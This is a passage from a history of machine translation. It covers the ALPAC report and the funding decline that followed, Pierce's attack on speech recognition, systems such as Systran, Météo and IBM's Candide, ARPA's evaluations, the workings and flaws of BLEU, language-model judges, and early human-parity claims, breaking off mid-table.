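ALPAC's best-known conclusion was that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that none was "in immediate prospect". The conclusion depended on ALPAC's definition, which counted output as machine translation only if it was useful "without recourse to human translation or editing". That excluded everything the Air Force post-edited. It was also a stricter standard than the one ordinarily applied to human translations, which the Air Force also paid people to review. The definition made the conclusion sound as if no working system existed, but it made little difference to the economic case, because ALPAC calculated the cost of post-edited output separately and found that JPRS was cheaper.

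A system at Oak Ridge met even this definition, provided that its output was useful. ALPAC wrote that it knew of only two attempts to give analysts raw output, and that both were unsatisfactory. But in 1964 Oak Ridge had begun giving scientists unedited translations from Georgetown's program. *Computerized Russian Translation at ORNL* (Jordan, Brown and Hutton, 1977) reports that the service translated only what someone requested, billed the user, and ran on a computer the laboratory already had. Scientists who knew the subject usually needed no post-editing. In an August 1964 letter, François Kertesz, who supported the service, argued that only the person who needed the information could judge whether having it immediately was worth the awkward English.

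Bozena Dostert later surveyed users of machine translation at Oak Ridge and in Europe. Jordan and colleagues report that 92.4 percent of her 58 respondents rated the translations "good" or "acceptable". If a human translation took three times as long, 87 percent preferred the machine's. Such detailed surveys are rare, and Bowker names a 1979 publication by Henisz-Dostert and colleagues as one of the few.

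Her survey appeared in 1973, too late for ALPAC, but the committee could have interviewed the first users. The survey probably overstates how satisfied a typical scientist would have been, because people who disliked the output had little reason to keep ordering it. Still, it is good evidence that some readers found raw output useful enough to pay for. But Titus reports that Oak Ridge translated only about 200,000 words a year. At ALPAC's prices, and assuming one reader per document, the service would have saved about $2,600 a year, so it alone could not have justified the $20 million spent on research.

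Titus thought the report's basic weakness was that its data were probably two years old. The administrators said that ALPAC had ignored newer information and that the Air Force's system had improved since 1964. But Pierce had submitted the report in August 1965, fifteen months before it was published, so most of the delay came after he submitted it. The Air Force did not take ALPAC's advice to rely on JPRS. Its translation centre was still using machine translation three decades later (Bostad 1995, *Machine Translation at NAIC*), although by then it had a different system.

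Hutchins criticizes ALPAC more broadly for considering only the needs of American scientists and government agencies and neglecting those of commerce and industry. ALPAC also concentrated on translation from Russian into English. In a sample from *Physics Abstracts*, 76 percent of the papers were in English, and ALPAC acknowledged that English-speaking scientists therefore needed translations less than anyone else. Its finding that there was no pressing need did not necessarily apply to a Japanese manufacturer or to the European Coal and Steel Community, which had to work in four official languages.

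The committee had a good defence, because three American agencies had asked it for advice on research they were funding, mostly in the hope of reading Russian. Benefits to European industry would have been a strange justification for their spending. Researchers had also encouraged sponsors to expect more than rough translations. *History and Present State of Machine Translation* points out that most researchers aimed at fully automatic output as good as a human translator's and gave almost no serious thought to how people could use anything less.

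This defence applies better to ALPAC's advice about the systems of 1964 than to its statement that there was no "predictable prospect" of useful machine translation. The committee could not tell from figures on wages, queues and translators how fast the technology would improve, so it had to rely on its judgement of the research. It conceded that nobody could rule out a sudden success, but thought one very unlikely. The researchers' own forecasts gave it little reason to be more hopeful. In 1954 Dostert had said machine translation was five years away, perhaps three. In 1967 Ross Macdonald, who by then directed the Georgetown project, told Titus that freely usable machine translation could be available in four or five years if a group like his received $150,000 a year.

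## What happened to funding and belief after 1966

When Macdonald made that forecast, the Georgetown project had received no funding for at least three years. Several other large American projects had also ended before ALPAC published its report in November 1966, as these dates from Hutchins show:

| Project | End of the work or its funding |
|---|---|
| University of Washington | 1962 |
| University of Michigan | 1962 |
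| Georgetown University | 1963 |
| Harvard University | 1964 |
| MIT | 1965 |
| Wayne State University | 1972 |
| University of Texas | 1975 |

### How much of the decline ALPAC caused

Margaret King (1984), in *When Is the Next ALPAC Report Due?*, wrote that the ALPAC report "effectively killed" American research. Slocum (1984) described a slower decline, in which disillusionment grew through the 1960s as the linguistic problems multiplied, with ALPAC as the climax. The dates fit Slocum's account better. Washington, Michigan and Georgetown had stopped or lost their funding before the committee existed, and Georgetown had for many years been the largest group in the country. Harvard's project ended in the year ALPAC began to meet, and MIT's in the year Pierce submitted the report, so the dates don't rule out that the committee influenced those projects' sponsors before it published anything.

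Companies were pulling back too. Itek opened the translation service that Gilbert King had described to ALPAC, but it closed within a few months. IBM had built four translating machines, partly with government money. By 1967 it had fewer language researchers, and they were more academic, with machine translation only one of their interests.

In March 1967 Titus described each government sponsor's position on machine translation. The NSF office that had funded it had dropped all direct support. The CIA said nothing in public, though people in Washington believed it agreed with ALPAC. The Army reported little effect from ALPAC. The Navy was looking for cuts because Congress wanted it to do less research of every kind, so Titus thought ALPAC might make no difference there. The Air Force, which had provided almost half of the $20 million, had hardly changed its programme and was still funding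 work at Bunker-Ramo, IBM, RAND, the University of Texas and Informatics. But a Defense Department spokesman complained that trade magazines had created "a climate of opinion" in which officials struggled to justify machine translation to their superiors.

So in its first few months the report clearly changed one sponsor's policy. It probably had a larger effect by keeping new projects from starting. Hutchins writes that there was no substantial American funding for some twenty years, and the disappointments of the early 1960s hardly explain such a long gap. After 1966, officials could cite the National Academy of Sciences when they rejected a proposal, and anyone who wanted to fund one had to explain why the Academy was wrong.

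Winfred Lehmann, who directed the Texas project, thought this was a double standard. He told Titus that if a surgeon's new heart pump failed at first, biologists would keep experimenting rather than shelve it and return to theory. ALPAC had in fact left room for experiments, but only as part of linguistics.

### Whether anyone funded the linguistics programme

Pierce's proposal for large centres of computational linguistics came with no promise of money. According to a covering letter that the National Academies published with the report, the Academy's Committee on Science and Public Policy had not weighed the proposal against the NSF's other programmes.

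The NSF moved computational linguistics to its Division of Social Sciences, which had supported linguistics for several years. Titus found that the division had renewed some existing projects, including one at the University of Pennsylvania for another two years, and expected new applicants. He doubted that the country had enough computational linguists to staff four or five large centres.

Martin Kay, who had helped to develop a translation system at RAND, gave a much bleaker account in *Automatic Translation of Natural Languages* (1973). He wrote that nobody had acted on any of ALPAC's positive recommendations, and that for almost ten years every application to study language with computers had met "a swift and categorical refusal". He misdated the report to 1963, so "almost ten years" is too long, and the NSF's renewals show that some applications succeeded. But he also wrote that computational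 linguistics now had fewer projects than before, which is hard to reconcile with several new centres. The NSF probably continued some individual grants but never funded the programme Pierce had in mind.

### "Almost shameful"

Hutchins recalls that for years after the report, an interest in machine translation was "almost shameful" and something to keep quiet about. People outside the field took its failure as a fact. Hutchins adds that information retrieval researchers, who had once seen translation as related to their own work, lost interest in it and in computational linguistics. Kay stayed in the field, but even he wrote that probably no other scientific enterprise had spent so much on so many projects "that promised so little".

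This belief went further than ALPAC, which had not declared machine translation impossible, as Kay pointed out.

The fear of a repeat persisted as money began to return. In 1984, when the European Community, France and Japan were again paying for large projects, King introduced a conference panel on whether another ALPAC was coming. Some researchers saw strong parallels with the years before 1966. Others were cautiously optimistic because they thought linguistics and computers had improved, and that researchers and sponsors now expected less.

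### Pierce on speech recognition

In 1969 Pierce attacked speech recognition in a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. He said the field attracted funders the way schemes for extracting gold from the sea do, and wrote that "to sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamour". *Fred Jelinek* (Liberman, 2010) quotes the letter at length.

The letter also made two serious arguments. Pierce thought that people recognise speech largely by guessing from what they already know, so a general "phonetic typewriter" would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of English. Bar-Hillel had argued much the same about translating "pen". Pierce also criticised the field's methods. He called its typical work "an experience, not an experiment" because, in his view, researchers built elaborate systems that did very little or failed for obscure reasons, and nobody learned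 anything definite from them.

Liberman believes that the letter was even more damaging than ALPAC's report. The letter certainly mattered at Bell Laboratories, where Pierce was a senior executive. Furui (2015), in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, writes that speech recognition research there stopped until Fumitada Itakura, visiting from the Japanese telephone company NTT, restarted it some years later. James Flanagan, who had arranged the exchange with NTT, said in Speech Technology's *James L. Flanagan, Recipient of the 2005 IEEE Medal of Honor* that his group began work on speech recognition around 1974. Pierce had retired from Bell in 1971 (Caltech Archives, *John Robinson Pierce Oral History Interview*), so the pause apparently continued after he left.

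Elsewhere it was short, if there was a pause at all. NTT's laboratory had started its own research in the late 1960s and carried on. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, recalls that ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, began a six-year project in 1971 with several universities and companies. IBM set up a group the following year, which Jelinek soon led. (IBM was worried that its customers would one day have all the computing power they needed, and someone pointed out that speech recognition would use a lot of it.)

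Liberman writes that Pierce's two interventions halted most American research on machine translation and speech recognition. That is too strong for speech, but he is right that much of the remaining work dealt with very limited problems. By Jelinek's measure, ARPA's test sentences were about as hard as choosing between two equally likely words at each step, and IBM's first task was about as hard as choosing among seven.

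IBM's researchers worked on speech recognition without first having an explanation of how a native speaker understands speech. For ordinary English, they used a large collection of text to estimate how likely each word was to follow the two words before it. Furui wrote in 2015 that many useful speech recognisers existed, although none was as good as a person. So Pierce had a point about what human-level recognition requires, but systems became useful without reaching that level. In the late 1980s IBM applied similar statistical methods to translation.

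### Systems that people used

Peter Toma, whose company had produced the "sea SVINKI" sample, drew on Georgetown's system for the program that became Systran. The Air Force replaced the Mark II with Systran in 1970. The European Commission bought an English-French version in 1976 and later added most of the Community's other languages. King found it ironic that some commercial systems descended from the system ALPAC had criticised most severely.

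Systran may not have translated any better than the Mark II. Kay describes an informal test by Wallace Sinaiko, who had a Russian paper translated by the Mark II in 1964 and by Systran in 1971. The paper was a professional translation of a 1,085-word English original, so Sinaiko could judge the results without knowing much Russian. The Mark II left 1.2 percent of the words untranslated and printed alternative translations for 6.3 percent. For Systran, the figures were 2.3 percent and 5.3 percent. Editors changed about 35 percent of the English words in Systran's version. They worked at about 400 words an hour, while human translators managed about 450 from scratch.

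Sinaiko warned that the results were far from conclusive. He used one short paper, and his counts do not show how many translated words were wrong. But unlike ALPAC, he compared old and new systems on the same text, and he saw little progress in seven years.

Systran's later success depended heavily on how its customers used it. Large organisations could have people edit the output before publication. Xerox went further and restricted the vocabulary and sentence structures in its English technical manuals. Systran could then translate them into French, German, Italian, Spanish, Portuguese and the Scandinavian languages with almost no post-editing. Garvin had fitted his rules to sixty sentences in 1954, but Xerox's writers could keep producing new sentences for Systran to translate, as long as they followed the restrictions.

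TAUM, a research group at the University of Montreal, built Météo to take advantage of the small vocabulary and few sentence patterns that forecasters already used in weather bulletins. Météo began translating Canadian bulletins from English into French in 1976. Canada's policy of two official languages created more demand for translation than human translators could meet, so the program was useful even though it could translate nothing else.

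TAUM then tried to translate aviation manuals and failed. The manuals were also technical and specialised, but they contained long strings of nouns, such as "fuel pump inlet pressure gauge". English doesn't mark which nouns in such a string belong together. A French translator usually has to spell out the relations with prepositions, so the program has to work them out first. Hutchins names these compounds as one of the problems that defeated the project, which ended in 1981. A narrow subject was therefore not enough if the language was still complicated.

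Two other narrow systems started around the same time as Systran. The French textile institute's TITUS, introduced in 1970, translated abstracts written in a controlled language. CULT, introduced in Hong Kong in 1972, translated mathematical texts from Chinese into English.

### Did the cut delay the field?

Rudolph Troike, whose field of applied linguistics had a stake in the answer, thought the cut had come at a good time because the existing programmes had largely exhausted what the computers and linguistics of the day could offer (Troike 1976). Kay took a similar view in 1973. A team could by then build a translation system far more cheaply and easily than ten years earlier, but he saw little evidence that it would translate much better. On its own, this lack of improvement proves little about the cut, since a field that has lost most of its money will probably progress slowly. Countries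 that kept funding machine translation provide a better test.

In France, a group at Grenoble worked from 1960 to 1971 on translating Russian mathematics and physics through an intermediate representation of each sentence's logical structure. One problem among several was that the program produced nothing if any stage of its analysis failed. The group's next system, Ariane, influenced projects around the world but never went into regular use. In the 1980s the European Communities paid for Eurotra, which was supposed to translate between all their languages, but by the end of the decade no operational system was in prospect.

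Soviet research also continued. *A Lost Croatian Cybernetic Machine Translation Program* (Skansi, Mršić and Skelac, 2019) reports that Soviet researchers had access to state-of-the-art computers, although the CIA had told Congress they were short of computer time. Their early results were poor in any case, and an Indonesian-Russian system of the early 1960s failed. From 1976, a centre in Moscow used relatively direct methods to build English-Russian and German-Russian systems. Igor Mel'chuk, who had developed a much more ambitious theory with six levels of analysis between sound and meaning, had to leave the country in 1977.

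Japanese researchers had started work on machine translation in the late 1950s. One of them, who joined the government's electrical laboratory in 1965 to work on translation between Japanese and English, later recalled that ALPAC's report had shocked the world (Asia-Pacific Association for Machine Translation [AAMT], 2022). But Nagao (1989) writes that the early Japanese work was mostly basic research with no practical application. News of Canada's weather service in 1977, and of European plans for a large project, persuaded people in Japan to try for practical systems. In the 1980s most of the big Japanese computer companies developed translation software. Many of their programs made little or no attempt to choose between the meanings of a word and relied on people to prepare the input and correct the output.

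The Japanese electronics industry's association, JEIDA, answered ALPAC point by point in *A Japanese View of Machine Translation* (1989). JEIDA wrote that if ALPAC had meant to judge the future, it was wrong about both the demand for translation and the progress of the technology. JEIDA also faulted the committee for almost completely ignoring how people could use machine translation. It still endorsed ALPAC's call for basic research and conceded that the systems of the time could handle only a limited range of language.

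JEIDA had good evidence on demand. It put the Japanese translation market at about ¥800 billion a year, with roughly 90 percent of the work between Japanese and English. (Its estimate of 18 to 23 billion pages a year must be a mistake. At the average fees it reported, that many pages would have cost at least ¥45 trillion.) It had less evidence on technology. It mostly pointed out that practical systems were now in use, and its own industry was selling such systems. An American panel for JTEC, the Japan Technology Evaluation Center, reported in 1992 that Japan regarded machine translation as a strategic technology, which is better evidence of Japan's needs than of the quality of the output.

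None of these countries had produced good general-purpose translation by the late 1980s. As with Systran and Météo, their systems succeeded where people restricted the input, corrected the output or accepted rough results. This suggests that American money spent on similar methods after 1966 would not have led to a breakthrough either.

Statistical methods might have done better. A post on the blog Earning My Turns, *These can be aptly compared with the challenges, problems, and insights*, argues that ALPAC predicted the future of language processing almost exactly wrong. According to the post, ALPAC expected progress from formal linguistics, but it came later from statistics, using ideas from communication theory that an engineer like Pierce should have known. But ALPAC was following a wider fashion. Liberman traces the decline of statistical methods to an argument Noam Chomsky published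 in 1957 and to AI researchers' view that intelligence was a form of applied logic. Without ALPAC, the sponsors might well have spent most of their money on more grammar rules.

Statistical translation also needs many texts paired with their translations. Hutchins (2010), in *Machine Translation*, notes that large collections became increasingly available only in the 1990s. IBM used the debates of the Canadian parliament, which exist in English and French. But paired texts already existed on paper in 1964, when human translators were translating thirty Russian journals in full. ALPAC quoted $4.09 per thousand words for typing Russian. If English cost the same, typing ten million words in each language would have cost about $82,000. The sponsors could have afforded this, but no one had given them a reason to fund it.

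Computing power was a harder limit. Early groups often had inadequate machines and spent much of their effort on storage and programming tools. Even IBM took until 1984 to transcribe speech in close to real time with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, and its system needed several specialised processors and required speakers to pause between words. A statistical translation project in 1967 would have had far less computing power, although an early start might have taught researchers which texts to collect and how to test their programs.

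The comparison between countries cannot rule out a delay. The United States accounted for about half of the world's spending in 1958, so no other country's results show what a programme of that size would have achieved. The other countries were also not independent of ALPAC or of one another. Titus heard that someone had distributed press releases in Germany, France and Italy repeating the committee's recommendations, and that the releases had held up at least one contract for a month. Canada's success influenced Japan, and the European Commission's first system came from an American developer.

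The cut more plausibly delayed the use of modest systems. Météo and the Xerox manuals required someone to look for a kind of text that a limited program could handle, and an organisation with enough of it to translate, but not a solution to the problem of meaning. Hutchins blames ALPAC for reinforcing an English-centred outlook that held back American work on other languages while Europe and Japan made progress. After 1966, American researchers had fewer reasons to look for uses for limited programs and much less money to try them.

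## Shared tests and automatic scores, 1988 to 2015

The American government resumed funding language technology through speech recognition, the field Pierce had attacked in 1969. By the mid-1980s many research managers shared his doubts. Liberman (2015), in *Why Human Language Technology (almost) works*, credits Charles Wayne with finding a way to address them. In 1985 Wayne, on loan from the National Security Agency to DARPA, designed a speech programme in which sponsors did not have to take researchers' word for their results. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, write that no other sort of programme could have won American funding at the time. Speech recognition then improved steadily and measurably. According to the blog Earning My Turns, this progress finally ended ALPAC's influence and brought DARPA's money back to translation.

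### The conditions attached to the money

At the start of a project, the organisers published a detailed definition of the task, a scoring program, and data for building and trying out systems. They kept separate test data secret. At intervals, every team ran its system on this unseen data, and a neutral agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), scored the output. The teams then had to reveal their methods to the sponsor and to one another. Researchers call such a contest a shared task, or common task.

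Liberman argues that this arrangement answered Pierce's complaints about deceit and the lack of definite knowledge. A team in a shared task could not choose the test material or how it was scored, so it had little room to deceive its sponsors or itself. When several teams work on the same data and disclose their methods, a better score is at least some evidence of a better method.

Liberman also describes how researchers who had objected to being tested twice a year unexpectedly began testing themselves every hour, because the scoring program was public. Most of the progress came from many small improvements that only frequent testing could detect.

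The use of published data and formal measures spread well beyond the funded teams. Liberman found that none of the 34 presentations at a 1983 conference on applied language processing used either. All 274 presentations at the main computational linguistics conference in 2010 used both.

Some people disliked the method from the beginning. According to Liberman, sceptics who agreed with Pierce said that you can't turn water into gasoline, whatever you measure, and researchers complained that it was like being back in first grade. Kenneth Church, who had helped revive statistical methods in the 1990s, raised different concerns after those methods became dominant. He and Hestness prefer testing to debates won by the highest-paid person, but they warn of "mindless metrics" and of a literature in which publication depends on little besides numbers. Church and Liberman (2021) add in *The Future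 of Computational Linguistics* that scores often overstate performance in real use, because the test data usually resemble the training data and real users' requests may not.

These objections weaken Liberman's answer on knowledge but leave his answer on deception mostly intact. A shared task can show which system did better on a test without showing why, or whether the test measured the right thing.

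Liberman thinks this change of culture probably mattered more than the growth of digital text or better statistical methods. That is hard to establish, since all three happened over the same decades. He also has an interest in the question, because he directs the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes shared data. The most important new idea in machine translation also came from a company that had started work on it before ARPA ran any translation tests.

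### Candide

In 1988 IBM's speech researchers proposed using statistics to translate. An anonymous reviewer for the COLING conference replied that Weaver had suggested this in 1949, that the field had recognised it as a mistake by 1950, and that "the crude force of computers is not science". The researchers later built Candide, which translated French into English.

Weaver had told himself that a Russian article was really English in a strange code. Candide's designers turned this into a calculation, which Berger, Brown and colleagues (1994), in *The Candide System for Machine Translation*, explain. They imagined that every French sentence *f* had begun as an English sentence *e* and become French on its way through a noisy channel. The program had to find the most probable original. By Bayes' theorem, that is the *e* with the highest value of

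P(*f* | *e*) × P(*e*)

P(*e*) is the language model, which estimates how likely the English sentence is, regardless of the French sentence. P(*f* | *e*) is the translation model, which estimates how likely the French sentence is as a translation of the English one. The translation model did not have to be very accurate about English word order, because the language model would give a badly ordered sentence a low probability.

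IBM built the language model by counting three-word sequences in a large body of English, as it had for speech recognition. It found about 75.3 million different sequences, but 53.7 million of them occurred only once, so even this much text gave poor estimates for most of them. Candide therefore combined these counts with counts of word pairs and single words, which are less specific but more reliable.

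The translation model learned from 2,205,733 pairs of sentences, mostly from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament. At first the program treated every French word as an equally likely translation of every English word. If "dog" appeared in a pair with *le* and *chien*, both began as equal candidates. But *le* also appeared in many sentences without "dog", while *chien* rarely did, so with each pass through the data the program gave *chien* a higher probability as the translation of "dog". Later stages of training added probabilities for how far words move and for how many French words an English word produces ("not", for example, becomes *ne ... pas*). Training took about 3,600 processor-hours on fifteen workstations, or ten days if they ran without a break.

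Candide used a fair amount of linguistics, although IBM's speech group was famous for the joke that its recogniser improved whenever it fired a linguist. Before translating, Candide replaced French verbs with their infinitives and a tense marker. It also rearranged phrases to make the two languages more alike, so that "my aunt's pen" took the same order as *le stylo de ma tante*.

Bar-Hillel's objection about the box in the pen still applied to Candide. The system could use only the surrounding words to choose between translations of a word, and it had no representation of the size of a toy box. Its designers accepted that it would sometimes choose wrongly. In their own test on 100 short, previously unseen parliamentary sentences, it translated 45 correctly in 1992 and 62 in 1993.

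### ARPA's evaluations, 1992 to 1994

ARPA tested Candide on newspaper articles, which were less like its training data. The agency also funded Pangloss, a Spanish system that three universities built from grammatical rules and stored knowledge, and Lingstat, a Japanese system from Dragon Systems that mixed statistics with linguistics. For comparison, the organisers included systems already in daily use, such as Systran and the Pan American Health Organization's Spanish system, Spanam.

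Their first methods did not last. White, O'Connell and Carlson (1993), in *Evaluation of Machine Translation*, describe a test in which professionals translated English articles into French, Spanish and Japanese. The systems then translated these versions back into English, and readers answered questions about the result. This was meant to make systems for different languages comparable. But when a reader got an answer wrong, nobody could tell whether the system or the professional translator had caused the mistake. Panels of translators also graded the output for errors, but they took 26 minutes a passage and found it difficult to agree.

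For 1993 the organisers switched to eleven readers who needed only English. White and O'Connell (1994), in *Evaluation in the ARPA Machine Translation Program*, define three measures:

- **Adequacy** is close to what Carroll called fidelity. The organisers cut an expert's translation into fragments, mostly of 5 to 20 words, and readers rated from 1 to 5 how much of each fragment's meaning they could find in the system's version.
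- **Fluency** is how well each sentence reads as English, also from 1 to 5. Readers judged it without reference to the expert translation.
- **Comprehension** is the share of multiple-choice questions that readers could answer from the system's version.

These are the results for French, where 1 is a perfect score:

| System | Fluency, 1992 | Fluency, 1993 | Adequacy, 1992 | Adequacy, 1993 | Comprehension, 1993 |
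|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systran | 0.466 | 0.540 | 0.686 | 0.743 | 0.813 |
| Candide | 0.511 | 0.580 | 0.575 | 0.670 | 0.729 |

Candide wrote slightly better English, but Systran kept more of the meaning. A likely reason is that Candide had a whole component devoted to producing probable English. Carroll's suggested shortcut of testing intelligibility alone would have picked the less faithful system.

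Systran's lead in comprehension is weak evidence. Every comprehension score that White and O'Connell report is a multiple of 1/48, so readers apparently answered only 48 questions about each system's output. They got 39 right for Systran and 35 for Candide. In January 1994 the order reversed, with Candide scoring 0.781 and Systran 0.684, the lowest of all the French systems. White, O'Connell and O'Mara (1994), in *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies*, write that Systran had improved on all three measures since 1993, but its comprehension score had fallen from about 0.81 to 0.684.

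The organisers had invited many more production systems for the January 1994 tests, and thirteen took part. A commercial system called XLT came first in French on every measure. Spanam did the same in Spanish, where Pangloss came last on every measure. In Japanese, Lingstat came first for comprehension but last for fluency and adequacy. ARPA had asked for revolutionary advances, but its tests showed that the research systems were still mostly behind systems already on sale or in use, which demonstrations alone might not have revealed.

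Even careful scores can be misleading when the formula changes. Candide probably improved between 1993 and January 1994, although its reported adequacy score fell from 0.670 to 0.638. In 1993 the organisers divided the average rating by 5, so the worst possible score was 0.2, while in 1994 they rescaled the ratings to make it 0. On the later scale Candide's 1993 score would have been about 0.59, though the two tests used different articles.

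ARPA had also measured how much the research systems helped human translators. In 1993, novices using Candide's output and editing tools took 62.5 percent as long as they did without them, and the quality was about the same. White and colleagues dropped these trials in August 1994 because the results depended so much on the translators' skill and the editing software. This gave them a cleaner comparison of the programs themselves, but they no longer tested translation systems in the way they expected most customers to use them.

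### How BLEU works

The January 1994 evaluation required thirty readers and 23,060 judgements, so researchers could not repeat it every hour. A program can score speech recognition by counting the wrong words, because there is one correct transcript, but a sentence usually has many correct translations. Translation researchers therefore had shared tests but lacked the quick self-testing that Liberman considers so valuable.

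Papineni, Roukos, Ward and Zhu of IBM offered a substitute in *BLEU* (2002). Their program compares a system's output, the candidate, with one or more human reference translations. It calculates the fraction of the candidate's n-grams, or sequences of *n* words, that also occur in a reference. It does this for *n* from 1 to 4, which gives four precisions, p1 to p4.

Suppose the reference is "the court rejected the appeal after a hearing on monday" and a candidate has "dismissed" instead of "rejected". The candidate is a good translation. Nine of its ten words match, so p1 is 9/10. Two of its nine pairs of adjacent words include "dismissed" and don't match, so p2 is 7/9. For sequences of three and four words, p3 is 5/8 and p4 is 4/7.

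The counts are "clipped", which means that a word can match only as many times as it occurs in the reference. Without clipping, a candidate consisting of "the" ten times would have a perfect p1. The reference contains "the" twice, so clipping reduces p1 to 2/10.

A system could also cheat by translating only the easy parts, so BLEU applies a brevity penalty, BP. If the candidate's length *c* is greater than the reference's length *r*, BP is 1. Otherwise it is exp(1 − *r*/*c*). The full formula is:

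BLEU = BP × exp[(log p1 + log p2 + log p3 + log p4) / 4]

The second factor is the geometric mean of the four precisions. Here the lengths are equal, so BP is 1. The product of the precisions is 9/10 × 7/9 × 5/8 × 4/7 = 0.25, and its fourth root is 0.71.

If we now replace "dismissed" with "granted", the court has done the opposite, but the score stays exactly the same, because to BLEU both words are just mismatches. Other candidates do even stranger things:

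| Candidate | Quality | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| the court dismissed the appeal after a hearing on monday | Correct | 0.71 |
| the court granted the appeal after a hearing on monday | Opposite meaning | 0.71 |
| the appeal after a hearing on monday dismissed the court | Nonsense | 0.71 |
| the court rejected the appeal | Correct but incomplete | 0.37 |
| the appeal was thrown out at monday's hearing | Correct | 0 |

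The last candidate scores zero because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference, and a single zero precision makes the mean zero.

BLEU's inventors designed it to score whole test sets, not single sentences. They added up the counts over the whole set, preferably with several references for each sentence, and expected such accidents to average out. In their own trial, the scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the ratings of judges who knew only English and 0.96 with those of bilingual judges. But these correlations were calculated from only five sets of translations, three by machines and two by people, so they had the same weakness as Carroll's.

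### What BLEU made possible

Researchers could now change a program and have a score within hours. Small groups that couldn't pay human judges could compare their results with those of large companies. In 2003 Franz Och showed how to adjust a statistical system's settings automatically to maximise BLEU or a similar measure on a sample of text.

Human judging continued alongside automatic scoring. Since 2006, the main shared tasks have been run by WMT, now the yearly Conference on Machine Translation. According to Graham, its organisers give the teams fresh documents found online, and many assessors then rate the translations without knowing which system produced them.

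BLEU also helped neural networks gain acceptance when they were out of favor. In 2014 Sutskever, Vinyals and Le of Google trained a neural network to translate English into French without separate models of phrases or word order. On a WMT test set its BLEU score was 34.8 out of 100, compared with 33.3 for a conventional statistical system. Church and Liberman report a suggestion that the field had been slow to accept neural networks because it could not check whether they were a good idea. They think shared benchmarks helped. By 2014 it was much harder for a reviewer to dismiss a proposal by appealing to what everyone knew, as a reviewer could with IBM's in 1988.

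### The evidence against relying on it

In *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (2006), Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn showed that a higher BLEU score did not guarantee a better translation. They compared Systran with two statistical systems on French parliamentary text. They trained one of the statistical systems on only 1/64 of the available data, and chose it because its BLEU score was just above Systran's. Human judges rated 300 sentences from each system for fluency and adequacy, and put Systran well ahead of this weaker statistical system.

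The likely reason is that the statistical systems had learned their phrasing from the same parliamentary proceedings that supplied the reference translations. Systran's rules produced different wording, and BLEU gives lower scores to wording that differs from the reference, even when it is correct. The same paper reported an Arabic test in which the entry that humans ranked first came sixth by BLEU. English speakers had edited that entry, so it too differed in kind from its competitors.

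Callison-Burch and colleagues wanted to keep BLEU for tracking changes to one system or comparing systems of similar design, but thought it unsuitable for comparing very different ones. Because a new approach to translation by definition differs from the old one, this limit made BLEU awkward to use for comparing the two.

Many researchers ignored the advice. Marie, Fujita and Rubino examined 769 papers from 2010 to 2020 for *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021). They found that 98.8 percent of the papers used BLEU and 74.3 percent used no other automatic metric. Researchers proposed at least 108 supposedly better metrics over the same period, but hardly anyone adopted them.

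The review also found that authors increasingly claimed an improvement from a difference in BLEU alone, without human judges or a test of statistical significance. Such a test cannot fix a bad metric, but without one readers cannot tell whether the higher score depends on the particular sentences in the test set.

Nearly 40 percent of the papers from 2019 and 2020 copied scores from earlier papers to compare with their own. This is only safe if everyone computed BLEU in the same way, and they often had not. Matt Post had shown in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (2018) that common differences in how researchers split text into words and treat capitals could shift a score by as much as 1.8 points. That is more than the 1.5 points by which the neural network had beaten its rival in 2014. (It does not overturn that result, which later systems and human judges amply confirmed.)

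Wayne had put a neutral agency in charge of the data and the scoring. Researchers who choose the test, run the metric themselves and copy their competitors' scores still use the terms of a shared task, but they have few of its safeguards.

### What has replaced BLEU

Researchers first turned to metrics such as COMET, a neural network trained to predict human ratings, and more recently to large language models that read a translation and score it. The Tencent Hunyuan Team (2026), in *Hy-MT3*, reproduces results from that year's WMT contest for metrics. The table below gives each metric's agreement with human judges, first on individual translations and then on the ranking of whole systems:

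| Metric | Type | Individual translations | Whole systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Language model | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Language model | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| COMET22 | Trained neural metric | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| spBLEU | BLEU on pieces of words | 0.566 | 0.885 |
| gemba-poly | Language model (Llama 3.3) | 0.510 | 0.884 |

The best language-model judges are clearly ahead, especially on individual translations, where BLEU was always weakest. Tencent's statement that all such judges clearly beat conventional metrics is too strong, because gemba-poly did slightly worse than spBLEU, a descendant of BLEU, on both individual translations and whole systems. spBLEU also ranked whole systems better than COMET22 did.

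A language model used as a judge may also favour certain systems. Tencent scores translations with its own method, TransRubric, and for its main comparison it averaged the scores from two judges, one of them DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, in the mode where it reasons before answering, also had the highest average of the systems compared. The same system came fourth when an OpenAI model judged the translations by another method. DeepSeek's translations may be the best, but a system should not help judge a comparison in which it competes.

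Researchers still check all of these metrics against human judgement. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) proposes using metrics to reduce human judging instead of replacing it. People rate a small sample of translations, and a metric scores a much larger one. Researchers use the small sample to measure how far the metric's scores depart from the human ratings, then correct the overall result. The fraction of human ratings saved is roughly the square of the correlation between the metric and the humans on the difference between two systems. A metric with a correlation of 0.6 would let researchers collect about 36 percent fewer human ratings for the same precision. A metric with no correlation would save no ratings, but it would not bias the result.

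## Claims that machines match human translators, 2016 to 2026

In September 2016 Google began replacing its statistical translation system with a neural network. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System: Bridging the Gap between Human and Machine Translation* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) described the new system. In March 2018 Microsoft went further and claimed human parity, meaning that judges could not distinguish the quality of its output from that of human translations. Both companies based these claims on human judgments instead of BLEU, an automatic score, so the results depended on who the judges were, what they read and what question they answered.

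### What Google and Microsoft measured

For each language pair, Google took 500 sentences from Wikipedia and news websites. People fluent in both languages compared translations by the old system, the new system and a human translator, and rated each from 0 to 6. These are the averages for four of the six pairs:

| Languages | Old system | New system | Human | Reported cut in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
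| English to Spanish | 4.89 | 5.43 | 5.50 | 87% |
| French to English | 5.05 | 5.34 | 5.40 | 83% |
| Chinese to English | 3.69 | 4.26 | 4.64 | 60% |
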